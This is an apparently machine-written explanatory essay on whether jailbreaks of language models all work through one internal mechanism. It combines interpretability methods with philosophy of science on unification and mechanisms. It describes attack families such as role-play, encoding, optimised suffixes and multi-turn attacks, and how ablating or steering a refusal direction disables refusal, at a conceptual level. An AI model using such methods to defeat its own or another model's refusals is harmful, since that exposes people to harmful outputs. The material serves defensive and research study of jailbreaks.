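# Whether One Mechanism Should Be Expected to Explain All Jailbreak Successes

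## What jailbreaks are and what one mechanism would mean

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. After this stage, the model will continue a request for help with a crime much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers then do safety training, in which they train the model further to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

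A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a model comply with a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) use essentially this definition in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. If a model already answers the plain request, there is no refusal to get around, so Ball and colleagues drop such requests from their steering experiments.

Researchers and hobbyists have found dozens of jailbreaks, and the prompts look very different from one another. Some researchers think they all work through the same change inside the model, while others think they exploit several separate failures, each needing its own defence.

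### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same kind of change to the prompt. Role-play attacks ask the model to answer as a character, or within a story, where its usual limits supposedly do not apply. Instruction-conflict attacks add instructions that the model cannot easily follow while refusing. Persuasion attacks give the model reasons why it should help. Encoding attacks disguise the request, for instance as a cipher or computer code, and language attacks translate it into a language that safety training covered less well. Optimised-suffix attacks append a string, often gibberish, that a search algorithm has tuned to make compliance more likely. Splitting attacks break the request into parts that look harmless individually. Multi-turn attacks, as *JailMeter* (2026) describes them, gradually lead the model towards the harmful answer over a conversation.

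Researchers have no agreed list of jailbreak types. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks into seven families, one of which is persuasion. *TERM* (2026), which tests a defence, also uses seven, but they include optimised suffixes and translation into other languages.

The word "mechanism" is used in two senses here. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, call their classification "mechanism-first" because it sorts attacks by how the attacker alters the prompt. In the dispute about one mechanism or several, the word refers to parts and activities inside the model, organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. Zhou, Sun and Meng complain in a survey that existing classifications describe the manipulation and leave out the underlying mechanism. The number of attack families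 therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms there are, since eight ways of altering a prompt could all work through one internal change and a single family could work through two.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. It needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests without any jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight models, first plainly and then in jailbroken form. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference, about 7.6 percentage points, the resilience gap.

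Studies define a successful jailbreak differently. According to the same benchmark report, some researchers count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt at answering, and others require that the answer achieve the harmful purpose. The definition changes which cases need explaining. Ball and colleagues read Qwen 14B's answers to an attack that splits up the request, which their automatic judges had scored at over 85%. They found that the model often just repeated the harmful question, so they excluded the attack from their analysis of that model.

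Two wordings of an attack can also have the same success rate but succeed on different requests. If one succeeds on requests 1 to 4 out of ten and the other on requests 5 to 8, each has a success rate of 40%, but together they cover 80% of the requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting this combined figure, which it calls union coverage, alongside the success rate of the best single variant.

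### Activations and directions

Success rates measure a model's outward behaviour. To study what happens inside the model, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes text. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) worked with five models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* Among these, Gemma-7b-it has 28 layers with 3,072 numbers per token in each, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers with 4,096.

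A list of two numbers is a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 3,072 numbers is an arrow in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the same arithmetic applies. A direction is a fixed arrow in this space along which some property, such as harmfulness, is thought to vary. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, as *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains. This may be how a model with a few thousand numbers per layer can handle millions of concepts.

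The simplest way to find a direction is subtraction. Ball and colleagues ran each harmful request through a model twice, once plain and once jailbroken, and subtracted the first activation from the second at the last token of the instruction. Averaging these differences over 282 requests gave them a jailbreak vector: the average change in activations that one type of jailbreak causes. Subtracting harmless requests from harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction in the same way. (An average describes the group, of course. Individual prompts in the group may depart from it a good deal.)

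Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To compute it, we multiply the vectors' matching components, add the products to get the dot product, and divide by both lengths. If the jailbreak vector for role-play is a = (3, 4) and the one for encoding is b = (5, 0), their dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. The length of a is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and b also has length 5, so the cosine is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so replacing b with (10, 0) still gives 0.6.

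A cosine of 0.6 is weak evidence of anything shared unless it is compared with the cosines between unrelated vectors. It would be remarkable for two random vectors in thousands of dimensions, which nearly always have a cosine close to 0. But a model's activations tend to crowd into a cone, so even unrelated ones can look alike. Ball and colleagues included unrelated vectors in their comparison to check for this.

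### Changing activations and reading them

Steering means adding or subtracting a vector from a model's activations while the model runs. If the output changes in the expected way, the vector has some causal influence on it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) warn in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that steering too weakly may do nothing and steering too strongly may produce nonsense.

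Ablation removes a direction altogether. Take a direction r of length one and an activation h. The dot product h·r gives the amount of h that lies along r, and the formula

h − (h·r)r

subtracts exactly that amount. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (2, 1). Then h·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The part to remove is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and what remains is (0.8, −0.6). As a check, the dot product of the remainder with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0: nothing along r is left.

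Steering by −r subtracts the same amount from every activation's component along r, so a component of 2 becomes 1 and a component of 0 becomes −1. Ablation sets both components to 0.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. Researchers train it to predict, for example, whether a jailbreak will succeed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. For example, a harmfulness probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1 gives the activation (2, 1) a score of 2 and classifies it as harmful. After ablation, the score is 0 and the probe classifies the activation as harmless. Non-linear probes, which Kirch and colleagues also train, can detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures.

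A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Levine gives the example of smoke, which makes a fire more likely when we see it but does not start one when we make it with a machine. Probing is like seeing the smoke, and steering is like making it. The refusal direction is of interest because, in several chat models, it predicts refusal and steering with it turns refusal on or off.

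Researchers using probes or subtraction must decide in advance which property to look for, but those using a sparse autoencoder don't. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first entry plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third, and the autoencoder is trained to favor this shorter description. Researchers then try to work out what each direction, or feature, stands for. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the result "an approximate decomposition", and Levine also questions whether the features are ones the network really uses or merely a convenient set of coordinates for describing it.

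### The two views

"Universality hypothesis" is Kirch and colleagues' name for the idea that the same features are behind jailbreaks across attack types. They find it stated or implied in the work of several groups, including Ball and colleagues. The single-mechanism view is the causal form of this idea. It holds that one internal change occurs in every successful jailbreak and causes it to succeed. Everyone agrees that each successful jailbreak has some mechanism, but the single-mechanism view adds that the mechanism is the same for all of them.

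The leading candidate for a single mechanism is a loss of perceived harmfulness. On this view, every jailbreak, whatever its form, lowers the model's activations along the harmfulness direction, and the model then treats the request as an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues suggest this cautiously, describing a shared component and allowing that the jailbreak vectors may have other things in common. This is a weaker claim than saying that one mechanism explains all jailbreak successes, since two different mechanisms can share a component.

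The several-mechanisms view is that successful jailbreaks work through two or more distinct mechanisms. There need not be one for each attack family. There might be one for each kind of harmful request, for example, and a single prompt might trigger more than one. Kumar and Ahuja lean this way when they distinguish global explanations, which cover all inputs, from local ones, which explain why a particular jailbreak succeeded. Kirch and colleagues found that their probes often failed on attack methods absent from the training data, and they conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They limit this conclusion by counting a feature as "universal" only if it is simple enough for current probes to detect, so their results are compatible with a shared feature that their probes missed.

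Kirch and colleagues point out that if the universality hypothesis is true, simple defences could work against many attacks at once. If it is false, defenders will need measures that adapt to the attack and the model.

The definition of a jailbreak doesn't settle whether successful jailbreaks share one mechanism. It specifies only a refusal at the start and a harmful answer at the end, not what happens in between. "Jailbreak success" thus groups cases by outcome, as "late arrival" groups trains. Late trains may share a cause, such as a signal failure on a line they all use, or have nothing in common except being late. Finding out whether jailbreaks share a mechanism requires examining the individual cases.

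### Claims that sound alike

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different claims, and the word "universal" causes the most confusion. In security work, a universal jailbreak is one technique that works on many requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the word this way in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, measuring universality by the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of the areas of misuse tested. By that measure, the models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had numerous universal jailbreaks, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had none.

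None of this bears on whether one explanation covers many prompts. A model could have no universal jailbreak but a thousand narrow ones that all work through the same internal change, or it could have two universal jailbreaks that work in unrelated ways. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported that testers had not yet found a universal jailbreak of that model, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. Both claims are compatible with jailbreaks sharing one mechanism or having several. They also concern a whole product, which includes classifiers and monitoring separate from the model, whereas the dispute about mechanisms concerns the model's own refusal. An attack on the product may have to get past a classifier as well as that refusal.

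Ball and colleagues, summarising the discovery of the refusal direction, write that suppressing a single direction is "sufficient for jailbreaking", but some jailbreaks may work in other ways. Similarly, if adding a vector makes a model refuse again whatever jailbreak it has been given, the vector may have undone what the jailbreaks did, or it may have forced a refusal by a separate route. To support the single-mechanism view, an experiment has to show that the jailbreaks themselves changed the model's activations along that direction, and that this change caused them to succeed.

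Jailbreaks could share a last step and still have different earlier causes. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model beginning an answer instead of a refusal, so all of them must look somewhat alike at that point. But an encoded request might not register as harmful, so nothing triggers a refusal. A role-play prompt might register as harmful while another part of the prompt blocks the refusal. Both would show up late in the model as low activation along the refusal direction. Kumar and Ahuja describe work that looks for causes in earlier layers that feed into this direction. Someone who says "one mechanism" about the last step and someone who says "several" about the earlier causes may both be right, but they would build different defences. The first would guard the last step, and the second would also try to repair what goes wrong before it.

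The claim that one mechanism explains all jailbreak successes within a model is weaker than the claim that the same mechanism explains them in all models. The stronger claim is hard to state in terms of directions, because cosine similarity is undefined between a vector of 3,072 numbers and one of 4,096. Equal sizes would not help much, since each model's training separately determines what its numbers represent. "The same direction in two models" can only mean that the same procedure finds a direction in each model and that the two directions have the same function.

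Some jailbreaks work on more than one model, and *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) takes this transfer as a sign of shared weaknesses. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but transfer is inconsistent. The MLCommons benchmark report notes that attacks optimised against one model or model family do not always work well on others. A prompt that succeeds on two models may also succeed for a different reason in each, and only measurements inside both models could show whether it does.

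## When a unifying explanation is a good one

If one internal change caused every successful jailbreak, researchers could replace many separate explanations with one. Philosophers of science call this unification, which means explaining many facts with few patterns of argument. Some of them have held that scientific explanation is unification. That claim has serious problems, but philosophers debating it developed good tools for telling a unifying explanation with content from an empty one.

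### Fewer laws

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept separately that gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law, obey Graham's law, and have the heat capacities they have. With the kinetic theory, they could derive all three from the fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also cover planets and falling stones.

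Counting facts is hard because anyone can join two laws with an "and" and call the result one law. Roche and Sober (2017), in *Explanation = unification?*, describe how Friedman tries to prevent this by counting only laws that are independently acceptable, which roughly means that we could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Experiments on gases give no evidence about falling stones, so "gases obey Boyle-Charles and falling bodies obey Galileo's law" still counts as two laws, and it explains neither of them. The laws of mechanics entail both laws, and Friedman thinks mechanics can't be split into parts that we could accept separately.

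The same trick can make two explanations of jailbreaks look like one, as in "Every jailbreak either hides the harm or blocks the refusal."

Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that Friedman's rule forbids too much, since joined laws sometimes explain things. For example, the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat. Roche and Sober think a small repair would fix this, which is to require that every part of the explaining statement be needed for the derivation. The gas example passes because the derivation needs both laws. "A and B" still can't explain A, because B isn't needed to derive A.

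Roche and Sober's own objection is more fundamental. They argue that what explains what shouldn't depend on the evidence people happen to have, but on Friedman's account it does. Suppose a broad law entails two narrow ones, and one research group has separate evidence for each narrow law while another has evidence only for the broad law. On Friedman's account, the broad law explains the narrow ones for the first group but not for the second. Friedman could say instead that two laws are independently acceptable if *some possible* evidence would support one without the other. But then "all F are G" splits into "all F that are H are G" and "all F that are not H are G", and every general law can be split the same way, so no law would explain anything.

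### Fewer and stricter patterns

Kitcher built a different theory in 1981 and extended it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He counts patterns of argument instead of laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives one of his examples, the schematic sentence "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". The filling instructions are to replace A with the name of a gene variant and P with that of a trait. If we put in the sickling variant and sickle cell anaemia, we get a true statement of genetics. An argument pattern is a series of such sentences, with filling instructions and a note of which are premises and which follow from them.

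According to Kitcher, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the best system of argument patterns, which is the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. A pattern is stringent if it tightly restricts the arguments that fit it. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, contrasts stringent patterns with catch-all ones that we could use to derive almost anything. Kitcher deliberately gives no formula for weighing the three criteria against one another, so two people can accept his theory and still disagree about a close case.

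Without the demand for stringency, the theory would favor empty patterns. For example, the single pattern "α, therefore α", where α is any accepted statement, derives every fact we know. Kitcher rules it out because it doesn't restrict the content of α.

Gijsbers shows that the problem comes back. We can collect the conclusions of any respectable pattern and write a new pattern that derives each of them from itself. If the filling instructions allow only statements from that collection, the new pattern is at least as stringent as the old one and yields exactly the same conclusions. Kitcher anticipated this and added the requirement that a pattern's unification is spurious if relaxing the filling instructions would let it yield any sentence at all. Gijsbers answers with the pattern "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon". However freely we fill in α, the conclusion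 is always that something is bigger than the moon, so the pattern passes the requirement but explains nothing.

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid the problem with a theory in which a body of knowledge becomes more unified when we derive data from something else, and less unified when we add a basic hypothesis. Deriving a fact from itself doesn't change the number of basic facts, so it adds no unification. A hypothesis that accounts for only one piece of data makes the whole less unified. Gijsbers considers this the better theory of unification but doesn't think it succeeds as a theory of explanation.

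### Unifying without explaining, and explaining without unifying

The best-known difficulty concerns the direction of explanation. A flagpole ten metres high casts a ten-metre shadow when the sun stands at 45 degrees. We can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the reverse, but only the first calculation explains anything. Kitcher replies that we already have a pattern that explains any object's size by how it came about and what has happened to it since. Adding a pattern that derives size from shadows would give us more patterns but no new conclusions. If it replaced the old pattern, we could no longer derive the size of any object that casts no suitable shadow.

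The reply works for flagpoles, but Eric Barnes found a case where it doesn't. Newton's mechanics lets us derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both kinds of derivation use the same laws and the same sort of information, so they are equally unified. Yet we ordinarily think that the present explains the future, and not the reverse. Kitcher can't easily answer that fundamental physics has no preferred direction in time, because he claims to recover our ordinary causal judgments from unification.

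If low activation along some direction accompanies every successful jailbreak, we can infer either one from the other, but only an intervention such as steering can show whether the low activation caused the model to comply.

Gijsbers also argues that unification can't distinguish laws from accidental regularities. Carl Hempel's stock example of an accidental regularity is that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. The statement may be true, but it doesn't explain why any particular member is bald. A feature shared by every jailbreak a laboratory happened to collect could also be accidental.

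Gijsbers concludes that unification is not sufficient for explanation. He thinks it isn't necessary either, because we can explain a surprising event by an even more surprising one. Roche and Sober give the simpler example of a rose and a fire hydrant that are both red. The right explanation disunifies these facts, because the rose has its colour for one reason and the hydrant for another. Together, the two reasons fully explain the match, even though it is a coincidence. Roche and Sober allow that unification might still be the key to how laws explain other laws, even if it fails for events like these.

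Successful jailbreaks could be like the rose and the hydrant. If two of them succeed for unrelated reasons, an account with two mechanisms is complete, and it would be a mistake to keep looking for a third, deeper one merely because there are two.

### The stringency test

Even if unification isn't what explanation consists in, Kitcher's demand for stringency is a good test of any proposed unifying explanation. We ask what the explanation excludes. Here are two claims about jailbreaks:

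- Every jailbreak moves activations from the refusing region to the complying region.
- Every jailbreak weakens the model's representation of harm.

The problem with the boundary claim is that it will fit every jailbreak success, past or future. A model's activations determine the probabilities of its next tokens. If the model refuses one prompt and complies with another, the activations must have differed, unless the different outcomes came from random token sampling. So if "the complying region" just means the activations from which the model complies, the claim is true by definition, apart from those cases. It resembles Gijsbers's pattern about the moon: "the activations were of the kind that leads to compliance, therefore the model complied".

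We can make the claim more specific by requiring the boundary to be flat, like the one a linear probe draws. The claim still excludes very little if researchers fit the boundary to the same prompts they want to explain. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 282 points into any two groups, barring special arrangements such as three points on one line. Researchers could label the prompts by tossing a coin and still find a boundary that sorts them perfectly. The claim excludes more when they fit the boundary to one set of prompts and test it on another.

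The claim that every successful jailbreak weakens the model's representation of harm rules out many possible results. A single successful jailbreak that left the representation as strong as it was for the plain request would refute it. If the weakening is supposed to cause the success, then restoring the representation should also bring the refusal back, and the causal claim fails if the model still complies.

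A stringent claim can become loose, though. Suppose a jailbreak does not weaken activation along the harmfulness direction. A defender of the harm claim may answer that the model also represents harm somewhere else, and that the jailbreak weakened that representation instead. This could well be true, but the defender has to specify where that representation is and how to measure it before testing. If "the representation of harm" comes to mean whatever stopped working when the model complied, the harm claim has become the boundary claim.

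Only a claim like the one about harm can support the single-mechanism view, because evidence favours a view only if it is more probable on that view than on its rival. If all jailbreaks work by weakening the representation of harm, a role-play prompt should weaken it too. If instead encoding hides the harm while role-play only blocks the refusal, the role-play prompt should leave the representation intact. On both views, encoded and role-play prompts end up in the complying region, so confirming this, even a thousand times, would not help us choose between them.

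A unifying explanation needs to be more than falsifiable. The claim that every jailbreak lowers activation along the refusal direction is also falsifiable, but it describes only the last step of how a jailbreak works.

### Whether unification is evidence of truth

If a unifying explanation passes the stringency test, does the fact that it unifies give us a reason to believe it? Roche and Sober separate this question from the question of what explanation is, and they agree that unifying hypotheses are often better supported than their rivals. In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold (2003) shows when this happens. The account is Bayesian, meaning it treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them on evidence. It says that a hypothesis unifies two facts if the hypothesis makes one of them informative about the other.

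Myrvold's leading example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which puts the Sun there. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and about every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's system, these two numbers are independent, because the backward motion comes from a separate small circle whose speed can be set freely. In the Copernican system, Mars appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the second number can be calculated from the first. Mars completes 1/1.88, or about 0.532, of its orbit in a year, so the Earth gains 0.468 of an orbit on it each year and takes 1/0.468 ≈ 2.14 years to overtake Mars again.

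The information that two facts p and q carry about each other is

I(p, q) = log₂ [ Pr(p and q) / (Pr(p) × Pr(q)) ].

The mutual information between two facts is zero if they are independent and positive if each makes the other more probable. To measure how well a hypothesis unifies the facts, Myrvold calculates their mutual information assuming the hypothesis is true, then subtracts either its value on background knowledge alone or its value if the hypothesis is false. The second version is easier to use when two views compete.

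Suppose a role-play attack and an encoding attack each have a 0.5 probability of succeeding on the same harmful request, whether or not they share a mechanism. If they work independently, the probability that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose that probability is 0.4 if they share a mechanism. The shared mechanism then unifies the two successes by log₂(0.4/0.25) = log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68 bits. Under the shared mechanism, learning that the role-play attack succeeded raises the probability that the encoding attack succeeds from 0.5 to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

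Myrvold then proves that the support two facts together give a hypothesis equals the support from each alone plus the degree of unification. In this example, neither success alone favours either view, so all the support comes from unification. Together, the two successes multiply the odds on a shared mechanism by 1.6, so even odds become 1.6 to 1. The calculation doesn't use a prior belief that nature is simple.

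The other possible outcomes matter just as much. The same numbers fix their probabilities:

| Outcome on one request | Shared mechanism | Independent attacks | Bits in favour of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.68 |
| Only role-play succeeds | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Only encoding succeeds | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.32 |
| Both attacks fail | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.68 |

So one mismatch cancels nearly two matches. If the attacks agree on eight requests out of ten, the total is 8 × 0.68 − 2 × 1.32, or about 2.8 bits, and the odds of a shared mechanism rise nearly sevenfold. If they agree on only five, the odds fall to about a ninth of their earlier value.

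The boundary claim scores log₂(1/(1 × 1)) = 0 on this measure. If two jailbreaks succeeded, then on any view both almost certainly crossed into the complying region, so learning that one crossed can't make it more probable that the other did.

### Disputes about the measure

Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's measure makes support too easy to obtain. We could always propose that two things match by coincidence, and this would make them just as informative about each other as a real common cause would. Myrvold (2016) replies with an example in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*. Two reports of ten coin tosses are identical. The first hypothesis is that both describe the same ten tosses, the second is that they describe separate tosses, and the third is that they describe separate tosses that happened to match. The identical reports favour the third hypothesis over the second by a factor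 of 1,024, exactly as much as they favour the first over the second. But separate tosses have only one chance in 1,024 of matching, so the third hypothesis started out 1,024 times less probable than the second, and the reports only make the two equally probable.

One hypothesis is that jailbreaks work through separate mechanisms that always happen to succeed on the same requests. It predicts the matches perfectly, but it doesn't deserve much initial belief without some reason why the mechanisms would succeed together.

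Myrvold also denies that an explanation gets extra support just for positing a common cause. Suppose a patient has two symptoms that could come from one disease or from two. If both explanations make the symptoms equally probable, we should prefer the single disease only if it is more common than the combination of the other two, which it may not be. So a preference for one mechanism behind all jailbreaks has to be based on something we know about models and their training, not on a general liking for single causes.

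Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025), in *Unification and Surprise*, think Myrvold leaves out one source of support for a unified theory. When we don't expect any unified theory to fit the data, finding one that does is itself evidence for it. In their toy calculation, scientists consider one unified theory and nine others, and think the unified theory twice as likely as each rival, which gives it a probability of about 0.18. If the scientists had also thought there was only a one in ten chance that any unified theory would fit when the truth was not unified, finding one that fits would raise its probability to about 0.66.

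However, the surprise has to be justified. Archaeologists and linguists tried to explain the spread of the Indo-European languages by a single event, either the expansion of farming or the rise of horse riding. Both explanations fitted the evidence available at the time, but later genetic work has made both more doubtful. Castellani and colleagues point out that the evidence was loose enough for someone to find a unified explanation whatever had happened, and they make the same complaint about conspiracy theories. Similarly, researchers who search thousands of dimensions for a feature that their jailbreaks share would probably find one even if the mechanisms were different. A shared feature is more impressive if they named it before searching.

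### What a shared mechanism should let us predict

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, studying some of them should help us predict others. In *Discussion*, a reply to Myrvold, Forster argues that the virtue of unification is better understood as predictive accuracy than as Bayesian support.

Newton's work on gravity is a good model for such a test. Suppose a single force directed at the Sun moves all the planets and varies with some power of distance. The hypothesis doesn't specify the power, but Newton showed that an orbit's orientation stays fixed only if the power is very close to −2, so one planet's orbit is enough to estimate it. That value then determines how the periods of all the planets depend on their distances from the Sun. If each planet had its own force, measuring one planet's force would be a poor guide to the others.

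The hypothesis that one direction carries every jailbreak's effect also leaves something open, namely which direction it is. Researchers can estimate it from role-play attacks and then predict what encoding attacks will do to the model's activations, and on which requests they will succeed. If the estimate is no better than a guess on the new attacks, the single-mechanism view loses support. (Kirch and colleagues' reservation about features that probes miss still applies.)

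Correctly predicting which requests succeed can be weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it appears, because safety training may cover some requests less thoroughly than others. Attacks with entirely different mechanisms would then tend to succeed on the same requests. Suppose uneven coverage alone raises the probability that both attacks succeed from 0.25 to 0.35. Two successes then favour a shared mechanism by only log₂(0.4/0.35), or about 0.19 bits instead of 0.68. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing requests that the model refuses about equally firmly when no attack is used, or by predicting the change inside the model as well as its answer.

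## When two failures count as having the same mechanism

To test whether two jailbreaks share a mechanism, researchers first need to know what counts as sharing one. Philosophers of science have worked on this question since the 1990s, mostly with examples from biology. They have no rule that settles every case, but their work helps separate the questions about jailbreaks that experiments can answer from those that depend on a researcher's purposes.

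### Mechanisms and their parts

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules of a neurotransmitter. These drift across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on the second cell, which changes its voltage. To explain the signal, we describe each stage and how it produces the next. If we write the stages as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever we can't say what that activity is.

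The explanation "The role-play prompt lowered activation along the refusal direction, so the model complied" has two such gaps. We don't know how the words of the prompt lowered the activation, or what the later layers did differently as a result. Machamer and colleagues make a similar point about penicillin. Pneumonia goes away because of what the drug does, and we don't learn what that is by naming the drug.

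They had neurobiology and molecular biology in mind and left open whether their account applied to other fields. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) extends it to deep neural networks, where the working parts may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a widely adopted minimal definition drops the word "regularly", so a mechanism may work only once. Under that definition, a jailbreak that succeeded a single time would still have a mechanism, though it would be hard to study.

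Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, gives the example of a pile of sand, whose mass depends on the masses of the grains but not on their colour. For harder cases he later proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to what a system does if it meets three conditions:

- The part lies inside the system.
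- Changing the part changes what the system does.
- Changing what the system does, for instance by setting it going, changes the part.

For a jailbreak, the second condition means that steering along a direction changes whether the model refuses. The third means that replacing the plain request with the jailbroken one changes the activation along that direction. A vector that forces a refusal through a separate mechanism would meet the second but fail the third.

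The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several objections to the test. Some parts that seem relevant fail it, so passing is at most sufficient for relevance. The third condition is also a problem because a system's behaviour is made up of what its parts do. We can't change the behaviour first and then watch the parts respond, as we would in an ordinary causal experiment. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich have since suggested that a part is relevant if it lies on the causal path between input and output. This suits language models, in which the prompt affects the answer layer by layer.

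### One memory or two

Memory is the standard example of splitting one thing into two. In the 1950s, surgeons treated a patient known as H.M. for life-threatening epileptic seizures by removing the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could still learn new skills, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. Researchers had already distinguished this kind of memory, called declarative, from the procedural memory that skills depend on. His case and further studies of people and animals led them to conclude that the two have separate mechanisms.

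Craver lays out the reasoning for dividing memory into two kinds. Declarative and procedural memory can break down independently, and things that can break down independently have different mechanisms. If what we took for one kind of thing has two different mechanisms, it is really two kinds.

The same argument would apply to jailbreaks if researchers found one change to a model that blocked encoding attacks but not role-play, and another that did the reverse. However, two steps in the argument have exceptions.

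The first weak step is inferring different mechanisms from independent breakdown. In *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), Bechtel points out that researchers have produced the same pattern in single artificial neural networks, where damage in one place impairs one ability and damage elsewhere impairs another. He concludes that the pattern alone doesn't establish totally separate pathways, but adds that these networks show it because their parts do different work. Such a finding in a language model would therefore be evidence for some division of labour between the two attacks' routes, though the routes might still overlap a good deal.

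The other weak step is the inference from two mechanisms to two kinds. A surgeon can remove one kidney and leave the other working, but this doesn't show that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Craver argues that we split a kind only if the candidates also differ in their surroundings or history, such as what triggers them, what they lead to or how they developed. Declarative and procedural memory differ in all these ways, unlike a person's two kidneys. Similarly, two jailbreaks that act on different neurons needn't be different in kind if both sets of neurons do the same job.

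Craver also restricts the argument to activities and properties. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had used similar reasoning to conclude that the self is an illusion. One of his examples was a patient, D.F., who couldn't recognise an object's shape by sight but could post a letter through a slot without error. Separate brain systems evidently handle the two tasks, and Ramachandran inferred that no single self does both. Craver replies that a self is an entity, like a mouse, and that a mouse contains many independent mechanisms but is still one animal. Jailbreak success is something a model does, so this restriction doesn't rule out splitting it.

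### How much detail to count

Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, uses memory to illustrate the point about types. No two hippocampi are alike, since they differ in shape, number of cells and connections. Much of the evidence also comes from animals, whose brains differ from ours. If we counted all these differences, there would be as many kinds of declarative memory as there are individuals, but if we ignored too many, we would miss real subtypes. Sullivan quotes Craver's conclusion that sameness depends partly on "judgments by people (in concert)" about how much abstraction the problem requires.

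We can describe jailbreaks at several levels too. At a coarse level, all of them might stop the refusal signal, which would make one mechanism. In more detail, hiding the harm and blocking the refusal would count as two. In full detail, every prompt changes the activations in its own way, and there are as many mechanisms as prompts. The right level depends on the task: an alarm on the last step needs only the coarse description, while a decision about what to retrain needs more detail. (If we go coarser still, we are back at the boundary claim.)

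Sullivan's main example of the problem is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells, which researchers produce by stimulating the cells electrically. Different laboratories use different patterns of stimulation, and the pattern affects how at least one of the enzymes involved responds. So Sullivan suggests that these laboratories may have been studying different phenomena under one name. There were signs of this from the start. When Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described the effect in 1973, they measured three indicators of strengthening, found all three together in only 29% of their experiments, and proposed two independent mechanisms.

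Each team of jailbreak researchers chooses its own attacks, models and definition of success, so two teams may reach different conclusions about mechanisms simply because they are explaining different things.

### What remains factual

Whether jailbreaks have one mechanism or several may be a factual question even if what counts as the same mechanism depends partly on our purposes. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, considers the worry that the same question about diseases has no factual answer, and thinks it goes too far.

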